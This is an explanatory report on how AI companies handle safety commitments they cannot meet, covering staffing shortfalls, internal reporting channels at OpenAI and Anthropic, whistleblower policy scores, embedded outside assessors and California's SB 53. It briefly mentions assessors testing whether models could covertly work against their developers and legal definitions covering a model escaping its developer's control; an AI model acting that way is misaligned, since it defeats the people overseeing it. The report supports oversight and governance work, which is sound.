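# Recording and escalating safety commitments that AI developers cannot meet

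## What an unmet safety commitment is

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems promise to take certain safety measures before they train or release a model. They may promise to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or to protect its files from theft. A *safety commitment* is a safety measure that an organisation has said it will take or is legally required to take. Sometimes the staff responsible find that they cannot do the work, or cannot finish it in time, because there are too few of them, the launch date is too close or a competitor is about to release a model. The gap between the commitment and what they did or can do is a *shortfall*.

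Medicine, pharmacy, engineering and aviation have dealt with shortfalls for much longer than the AI industry has, and they have developed routines for them. Typically, someone records the gap and *escalates* it, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority to decide on it. By comparison, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first safety policy only in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

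### Where commitments come from

A policy of that sort is a *safety framework*, meaning a company's published rules on testing and safeguards for its most capable models. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve texts against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores apply to the documents, not the companies' conduct, so a company with a poor score may still test its models well. They also found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. Such wording contains no definite commitment that a company could fail to meet.

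Promises also differ in strength within a single framework. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic distinguishes between plans it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It has promised to discuss any missed roadmap goal in its next published risk report, but has not promised to hold back a model.

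Law is another source of commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which also requires a framework. The framework written for the law may be a separate document from the better-known one. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the company writes one submission for the law and another "for real". When the documents are separate, employees have to find out which one contains the commitment that their team cannot meet.

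Other commitments never reach the public. Most software companies keep internal launch requirements, which are checks a team must finish before releasing a product, and missing one may not break any published promise. A company may also promise people or computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, came close to such a promise with its expectation that one of its security standards would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security and related areas. These figures are useful because anyone with a staff list can check them. Some individuals also have professional duties. A doctor, pharmacist or licensed engineer answers to a professional body as well as an employer, and a manager cannot waive the duty owed to that body. AI research has no general licence of this kind.

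### How staffing, deadlines and competition produce shortfalls

The simplest cause is a shortage of people, or of people with the right skills. Safety projects can compete for staff with each other as well as with commercial work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in May 2026 the company moved the target date for part of a security research project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for a different security goal. Whoever controls headcount can fix this kind of shortage, but has to give up something else to do so.

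Deadlines are harder, since some work does not go faster with more people. A test may have to wait for the final version of a model or for the result of an earlier test. Anthropic warned in one of its roadmap goals that interpretability work on new models, which examines their inner workings, risked "taking longer than initial release dates". In such cases, it is up to the person who sets the date to fix the problem. Safety rules can also set harmful deadlines. Anthropic found that an early requirement to run full evaluations every three months pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

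Competition contributes to unmet commitments largely through the other two causes. A rival's expected launch pulls the date forward and makes it harder to move engineers from product work to safety work. Competition can also change the requirement itself. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and the researchers warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

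No team can remove this cause. A manager can assign two more people to help an evaluator, but no one at the company can postpone a competitor's launch. People disagree about whether a single company can remove it. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem because, if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and it has not yet made an equally strong case for its own. If a careless competitor is close behind, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

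The argument is serious, though it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, and it leaves open how long a single developer can delay. One company can evidently resist some of the pressure for a while, although it cannot remove the source. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, with no agreement that bound its rivals to do the same, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, believes that example can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that other companies become more interested in a safety practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He bases this on his own experience of recruiting, and he also asks for legislation in the same essay.

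### A worked example

In one invented case, a company's launch rules require an evaluation of whether a new model helps users break into computer networks. The evaluation takes 30 person-days, but only two people are assigned to it and the launch is nine working days away.

Two people working nine days supply 18 person-days, which is 60% of the requirement and leaves 12 person-days undone. To finish by the launch date the team would need 30 ÷ 9, or about 3.3 people, so in practice four. To finish with two people it would need another 12 ÷ 2, or six working days. (This assumes that the tests divide neatly and that one person's day is worth as much as another's, which is generous.)

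The number of people needed depends heavily on when somebody asks for them. Four people working from the first morning would supply 36 person-days, which leaves six for teaching the newcomers. If the two extra people start after day three, the four can just finish. If they haven't started by the end of day five, 20 person-days of work remain with four days left, so the team needs five people. After day seven it needs eight, and by then it is hardly worth asking.

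### The possible responses

Adding resources keeps the requirement whole, and so does delay. In the example that means two more evaluators or six more working days.

Narrowing the release is less obvious. The company could launch to a small group of vetted customers, or switch off the model's ability to run code until the evaluation is complete. Anthropic listed such measures in version 2.2, including blocking certain responses and substituting a less capable model in one subject area. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further in late November 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A narrower release helps only if it prevents the particular danger that the missing tests would have examined. For example, limiting access to vetted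 customers does little to stop someone from stealing the model.

The company may instead proceed with the requirement unmet. *Risk acceptance* is a named person's recorded decision to do so. A *waiver* is formal permission not to meet a stated requirement, usually limited in time or scope. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals, which it retired in October 2026, included a waiver. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework, "can (and usually will)" let staff use a new model internally for a time before the audit of its behaviour is complete, as long as the audit and a second approval follow within a reasonable period. This shows how a waiver can become routine, which is why the time limit and the second approval matter more than the first approval.

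Of the possible responses to an unmet commitment, outsiders find a rule change the hardest to judge. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason may well be sound, but a company that merely wanted an easier rule could give it too. Timing helps a little, because a company looks better if it amends a requirement before a team has trouble meeting it than if it does so afterwards. Anthropic now says it will strive to avoid making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. The research organisation GovAI reviewed the larger rewrite of February 2026, in which Anthropic gave up promises that it no longer thought it could keep alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's review, concludes that honesty about constraints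 is better than commitments that nobody will follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

The last response is to proceed without telling anyone. The two evaluators do 18 person-days of work, the developer releases the model, and the people who approved the release believe the evaluation is complete. This requires no decision, so it happens by default when the other five responses stall.

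### Shortfalls, disagreements and misconduct

In a shortfall, everyone can agree on what the rule requires and that the work is not done. A technical disagreement is about the rule or the science. For example, one evaluator might think the last 12 person-days of tests would add nothing, while a colleague thinks they are the only tests that matter. More staff would not settle this. Resolving it requires someone with the authority to interpret the rule, and perhaps a *formal dissent*, a recorded objection that a higher authority must answer with reasons. If a manager who knows about the missing 40% writes "evaluation complete" on the launch form, the false statement makes it misconduct.

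These categories can overlap in practice. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it counted the late evaluations as a shortfall. It also counted its replacement of some tests, which under one reading of the policy would have required it to amend the text as well. A shortfall can also become misconduct once someone decides to hide it.

The sorting matters because different channels handle different problems. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned one process for reports of noncompliance and separate pathways for other issues, including "implementation challenges". On day one, the evaluators in the example have broken no rule and can only predict that the company will break one on day nine. A channel for investigating violations may be a poor place for them to ask for two more colleagues. In healthcare, a worker can raise this kind of problem without accusing anyone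 by using a *staffing objection*, a written notice that staffing or workload does not allow safe work.

*Whistleblowing*, which usually concerns hidden or dangerous conduct, means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a special internal channel, to an authority or to the public. The reporter may then face *retaliation*, which is harm that an employer does to an employee for raising a concern. A report is a *protected disclosure* if the law forbids the employer to punish the reporter for it. Nobody knows who made an anonymous report, whereas a few people know who made a confidential one and must not pass the name on. An employee who mislabels a staffing problem as wrongdoing may start an investigation when the team only needed a later date. Mislabeling a real danger as a staffing problem can be worse, because the employee may raise it in a way that the law does not protect.

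### What a remark in a meeting loses

In the earlier example, one of the two evaluators might tell the weekly launch meeting on day two that the evaluation "will be tight". People nod, and the minutes read "evaluation in progress".

She has told the truth but conveyed almost nothing useful. The launch manager has heard that colleagues are busy, but not that 12 of 30 person-days will be missing, or that two extra people would close the gap if they started by the fourth morning. Nobody has asked him a question, so he owes no answer, and two days later the easiest remedy is no longer available, though nobody decided against it.

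On day nine, the executive who approves the launch sees good results from the tests that ran, but nothing on the page shows which tests did not run. The team has done sixty per cent of the work but may have gained less than sixty per cent of the assurance, because if it began with the quick tests, as people tend to, the missing ones may be the hardest and most informative. Since the executive does not know about the gap, she cannot decide whether to accept the risk, and she sets no date for finishing the work after launch.

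The lack of a record also causes problems later. If a customer uses the model to break into a network, the company will not be able to tell whether someone considered the gap or everyone forgot it. The evaluator will have trouble proving that she spoke up. The next team, with the same rule and the same two people, will have no figures to support a request for four people. A few lines written on day two would have prevented most of this, and engineers have standard forms for such notes.

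### What kinds of evidence can show

Written rules, such as company policies, statutes and professional codes, show what someone has promised or must do. They are weak evidence of what people actually do, since a company can act worse than its text or, as the low framework scores suggest, better. Admissions, disputes and accident inquiries show what can happen, often in great detail. But they come to light because something went wrong or somebody talked, so they can't be used to estimate how common shortfalls are. Inquiries that begin with a disaster also make earlier warnings look much clearer than they did at the time. Surveys and experiments are needed to study frequency and causes. Survey results depend on who chooses to answer and what they are willing to admit. An experiment can isolate why people stay silent, but usually in a staged situation where speaking up is far less risky for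 participants than it would be for an employee.

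## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An evaluator who records on day two that 12 of 30 person-days will be missing still has to report it to somebody. Her manager is the obvious choice and often the best one, but she needs another route if the manager does nothing or set the launch date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for such routes, but neither set makes it obvious where to report a staff shortage that involves no wrongdoing.

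### OpenAI's two processes

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer version on 12 January 2026. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows employees, interns and contractors to report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", and the company handles the two differently.

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, to the compliance, personnel or legal teams, or to the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Misconduct here means conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns the case to an investigating team, and may notify its board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine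 whether anyone broke a law or policy. The findings then go to the appropriate manager, who decides the outcome and any discipline with the investigator. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In certain cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

A safety concern is a good-faith belief that one of OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers employees to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable doing that, or who raises a concern without getting it addressed, can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time.

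The compliance team then consults subject experts, and together they try to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If so, they can leave the decision where it is. Otherwise they may take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says that this review is not a formal investigation, and warns that some reporters will be dissatisfied because people can disagree about safety in good faith. The reporter learns when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for it.

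### Where an understaffed evaluation would land

OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Its examples of misconduct include violations of AI safety law and "intentional violations of OpenAI policies". Which category a missed commitment falls into therefore depends mostly on intent. If two evaluators run out of time, they have not intentionally violated a policy, so their unfinished evaluation belongs in the safety review.

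A manager's conduct could change that. If he knows that tests are missing and launches anyway, without the authority to waive the launch rule, he has arguably violated the rule on purpose. The law could change it too, since OpenAI applies the word "intentional" only to breaches of its own policies. If OpenAI had promised the missing test in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the shortfall might be a legal violation, and therefore misconduct, even though nobody meant it. The employee does not have to work this out before she reports, because the compliance team accepts both kinds of report and OpenAI tells staff to report even when they are unsure whether something is misconduct.

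In the worked example, the evaluator might send her figures to the compliance team on day two. The safety review suits her case rather well, because the executive who will approve the launch does not yet know about the gap and the compliance team can correct that with one message. But the team has no stated duty to find two more evaluators or to move the launch date. If the executive reads the message and accepts the risk, the review has achieved its purpose and the launch goes ahead.

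The timing is a worse problem, because the two extra people have to start by the fourth morning. OpenAI's misconduct deadlines don't apply to the safety review, and even if they did, the acknowledgement could arrive at the end of day four and the 30-day update about three weeks after the launch. For a problem that lasts nine days, a written note to her manager is probably still faster, and OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly.

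OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who makes a good-faith report of either kind or refuses to take part in misconduct. The protection for refusal would help an evaluator who won't sign a false "evaluation complete", but it does less for one who refuses to work on an understaffed launch, because understaffing is not in itself misconduct. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exclusion is reasonable, but if an evaluator gets a poor review a month after her report, people could disagree about whether the review was retaliation.

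OpenAI does not appear to have changed the policy since January. In October, Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) still cited the January text in its coverage of a dispute over staff dismissals.

### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic published its equivalent, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, in December 2025 (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). According to the change log, Anthropic revised the document internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, adding more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

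To request an investigation at Anthropic, an employee sends a report by email or through an anonymous hotline. An informal question does not trigger one. The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates by default, though the policy names alternative recipients for reports. The board receives quarterly updates. Anthropic also protects employees who refuse to take part in suspected noncompliance. This protection may be more useful than OpenAI's rule on refusals when a company falls short of a commitment, because a company can fail to comply with its policy without anyone intending it.

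The default investigator is an awkward choice for some shortfalls. Under the roadmap goal that Anthropic has since retired, the same officer could grant a waiver for a late audit. If he had granted one, an employee who reported the missing audit by the default route would have been asking him to judge his own decision, though he might have been able to explain the delay quickly. The alternative recipients exist for such cases. In the original version, a report about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit project that advises people inside AI companies on raising concerns.

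The policy's scope is narrow. As AIWI points out, it does not cover other kinds of misconduct or all violations of law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. It also excludes internal launch requirements that are not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy and, on a plain reading, missed roadmap goals, which are not hard commitments. For other safety matters, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where employees can suggest safety improvements.

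If only the launch rules require the computer-intrusion evaluation in the example, the noncompliance policy doesn't apply, and the evaluator can go only to her manager or the general forum. If the Responsible Scaling Policy requires it, she can ask informally on day two whether a launch after 18 of the 30 person-days would count as noncompliance. This may be the most useful provision for her in either company's policy, because she can ask without accusing anyone, and a clear yes would give her manager a strong reason to find two more people.

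If the company launches without finishing the tests, she can file a formal report. An investigation can then establish what happened and perhaps prompt the company to finish them, but it comes too late to affect the launch decision. If the board hears of the matter only through its quarterly update, it may find out up to three months later.

### What other developers make public

Employees at other companies may have good reporting channels, but very little about them is public. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, contains the fullest comparison. It graded nine developers on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026.

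Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct describes channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers the wider workforce as well as employees. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. It chose the strongest option on timing: acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, with a right to go to company leaders or regulators if the company misses a deadline. But the Future of Life Institute gave it 0 out of 10 for prompt acknowledgement in the 2026 index. Without the internal policy, nobody outside Google can tell whether the answer changed or the raters did not accept it.

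Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available only to the people it covers. Meta told the institute that it was also developing a procedure for reporting noncompliance with its own safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. As in Anthropic's quite similar arrangement, the recipients would know the subject but might have made the decision being reported.

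xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has no public policy either. It has stated that employees can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In the 2025 survey, the only reportable concern that it selected was a violation of law, although the Future of Life Institute had also offered violations of the safety framework and pressure to compromise safety standards. An understaffed evaluation that broke no law would therefore have no obvious place there.

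Mistral, the French developer, reports that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel but has not published the policy. The index does not grade Microsoft, but cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of the many large firms that are open about their reporting systems, including by publishing annual statistics on their use. By that standard, the AI developers are behind ordinary corporate practice.

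### How outsiders rate the policies

For the index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It drew most of the criteria from the international standard ISO 37002, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. The criteria fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group scores.

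| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

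One criterion, which comes close to addressing shortfalls, covers protection for people who report inadequate risk management, including pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10 on it. On paper, then, company rules at all four protect an evaluator who reports that a launch date leaves too little time for safety tests.

The weak scores are for what happens after a report is made. Anthropic received 0 both for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. OpenAI received 10 for both. It had said in the 2025 survey that it had no specific timelines, so the deadlines added in the January 2026 revision were an improvement. However, they apply to misconduct reports and not to the safety review where most shortfalls would go. No company received any points for measuring whether its system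 works or for having an outsider certify it. Only Meta received points for training.

The small differences at the top mean little. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes largely from the four AI criteria, which carry as much weight as the eight on channels. If all 29 criteria counted equally, both companies would score between 5.8 and 5.9. The institute's zero for OpenAI on anonymous two-way reporting also looks like a mistake, because OpenAI's policy describes the Integrity Line as a way for the company to communicate with anonymous reporters. With full marks there, OpenAI would be almost level with Anthropic under the institute's own method.

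Google's 5.6 warrants more caution because it depends heavily on survey answers about documents that outsiders cannot read. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify company claims and must assume official reports are truthful. Like the framework scores by Stelling and colleagues, these numbers reflect what companies have written down or declared, not how they behave.

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's three-page 2024 Raising Concerns Policy with a group of legal scholars and practitioners and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, five of which it considered critical. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment of the new 13-page version, found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the critical ones. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the feedback, so AIWI's influence is hard to judge.

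Several of the gaps that AIWI still found would matter to the evaluator. OpenAI describes no way for her to appeal the outcome or go directly to the board's safety committee. It is unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives and the legal department, or whether she could enforce in court any company promises that go beyond her statutory rights. AIWI also noted that the policy does not commit to several of California's requirements, such as monthly updates to the reporter, though OpenAI may meet them in practice.

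The two raters sometimes interpret the same text differently. AIWI listed a separate process for escalating misconduct by senior leaders among the missing commitments, but the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for a channel of that kind. The institute also used OpenAI's survey answers, which may explain the difference. An employee could not tell from the policy alone where to send a complaint about an executive.

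AIWI advises people to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern inside a company. That seems excessive for an evaluator who is asking for two more evaluators, but less so if the evaluator suspects that somebody is hiding the shortfall.

### Why most policies remain private

In July 2025, AIWI began the Publish Your Policies campaign with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, argues that many of the risks in AI development are visible only to insiders, so their reporting channels have to work. Outsiders cannot check a channel unless its rules are public. The Future of Life Institute adds that a private policy can hide restrictive terms.

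AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its policy. At Level 2, it also publishes how many reports it received, what it did about them and what happened to the people who made them. In December 2025, four of the six major developers that AIWI tracked had not reached Level 1. Anthropic had begun working toward Level 2 by committing to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of its reporting system, and it had informally given some usage figures to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Such figures would be more informative than scoring the policy texts again. If a company with thousands of employees receives no reports about missed safety work, either there is none to report or people are avoiding the channel.

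The companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI left blank a question in the 2025 survey that asked for a reason. Anthropic answered that it expected to share more soon, and did so. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered its questions about publication. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that an AI company he declined to name sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

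Transformer acknowledges that executives legitimately fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or that the company will become unmanageable. In the note accompanying its policy, OpenAI says it still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to national security. These concerns are a good reason to keep the content of individual reports confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules for making a report, and OpenAI publishes its rules.

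Publishing a policy exposes it to line-by-line criticism. Transformer, for example, objected that OpenAI's 2024 channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the reporter. The 2026 version gives the compliance team the central role. A company that wants to avoid such public scrutiny could instead show a private policy to an outside auditor, who would then publish a verdict on it, as a participant in the online discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* suggested.

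### Embedded outside assessors

An assessor who works inside the company but answers to another organisation could give employees another reporting channel, and might learn of a missing evaluation without anyone filing a report. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies bring in outside evaluators on this basis, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). At the end of that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document, agreeing among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

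Anthropic has gone furthest towards the original idea. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to block these assessments and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

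METR is the only assessor with this degree of access so far. Anthropic has also created a middle tier of assessors, who receive less information but can publish without its approval, and a lower tier for narrow reviews, whose assessors need its permission to publish. The tier makes a large difference to an employee with a concern, because an assessor in the lower tier might learn about the missing tests and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

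The evaluator in the example could tell a METR researcher about the 12 missing person-days in an ordinary conversation, and Anthropic would have no general right to keep the finding out of METR's report. However, the announced terms give METR no power to delay a release or assign staff. Its influence comes from publication and from how managers act when they expect it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that this falls short of Altman's pledge to match employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the less demanding promise in the White House document.

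Apollo's terms show how difficult it can be for employees to report concerns through an assessor. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers so. This restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but it also means that an employee would need to point Apollo to evidence, such as a test log with 12 days of work missing.

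The subject would also have to match what Apollo is examining, which is whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo might reasonably decide not to pursue an unfinished test of whether a model helps criminals break into networks, because that is a different subject.

Employees also need to know what they may tell an assessor. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October believe they lost their jobs over communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it attributed the dismissals to violations of its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, a cautious employee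 would want written permission before discussing an unfinished evaluation with an assessor.

Embedded evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Before METR arrived, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This matters to an employee deciding whom to tell about a shortfall, because a firm with other contracts at stake may be slow to press the company about it.

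Assessors can run short of people too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests, leaving some things unreviewed. Krell bases this on security audits elsewhere, not on knowledge of METR's work. But if he is right, an assessor is more likely to find a missing evaluation when an employee points it out.

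## What the law requires and protects

An evaluator who reports an unfinished test to her manager or a hotline is relying on her employer's promise not to punish her. A court might not enforce that promise, so she also needs to know what the law protects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law, which leaves a gap for missed safety commitments. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not break any law, so someone who reported the release could lose her job and have no legal claim.

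California's governor had requested the report, and three months after it appeared he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It closes much of the gap, but it protects people who report a violation after a launch more than those who warn of one beforehand.

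### How a published policy becomes a legal duty

The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its framework therefore breaks state law, although only California's Attorney General can sue for a fine.

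The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reviews its tests and safeguards before a release, and makes sure that staff carry all this out. The legislature did not set a minimum number of tests or evaluators. A company that promises 30 person-days of testing has to deliver them, so it has much less discretion than one that promises "appropriate" testing.

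A company can also change its promise, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If two evaluators cannot finish a test, their company could apparently drop the requirement before the launch and explain the change after customers have the model.

The law limits a large developer's freedom to hide a commitment it did not meet. The developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who knew that 40% of a test was missing could hardly use that exception to defend a published claim that the test was complete.

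### Which reports California protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) if the theft leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death.

A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the company has violated SB 53, or that its work creates a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

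The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a model's potential to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

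This creates a problem in the worked example, where the unfinished evaluation tests whether a model helps users break into computer networks. A hacker who directs the model is arguably providing human oversight, so the attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The framework required by law also only has to address catastrophic risks, so the company may not have needed to include this test. The evaluator's legal position would be much stronger if the missing tests examined whether the model attacks networks by itself or helps someone make a biological weapon.

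The statute protects a report that the developer "has violated" the law, but on day two the evaluator can only predict that it will. Unless she can also point to a catastrophic danger, the warning most useful to her company may have less protection than a complaint on day ten.

An employee does not need a special form to make a protected report. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over her, and any other covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, so an ordinary email to her manager can count. The list does not include journalists or outside assessors such as METR, even assessors who work in her office.

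### Anonymous reports and remedies

A large developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The threshold is lower here, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a violation or a danger. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

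Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either through notices at work or in writing once a year. Luskin (2025) criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomed the secure channel and the posting of rights. However, a monthly update is of little use for a problem that lasts nine days, and SB 53 does not require the company to answer before it launches.

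A covered employee can sue over retaliation, such as dismissal. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If the employer cites complaints about her work, it has a reasonable defence if her manager documented them before she reported anything, but it will struggle if they began a week after her report.

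The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. When deciding, it must consider whether the employer's behaviour would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the employer pay her lawyer's fees.

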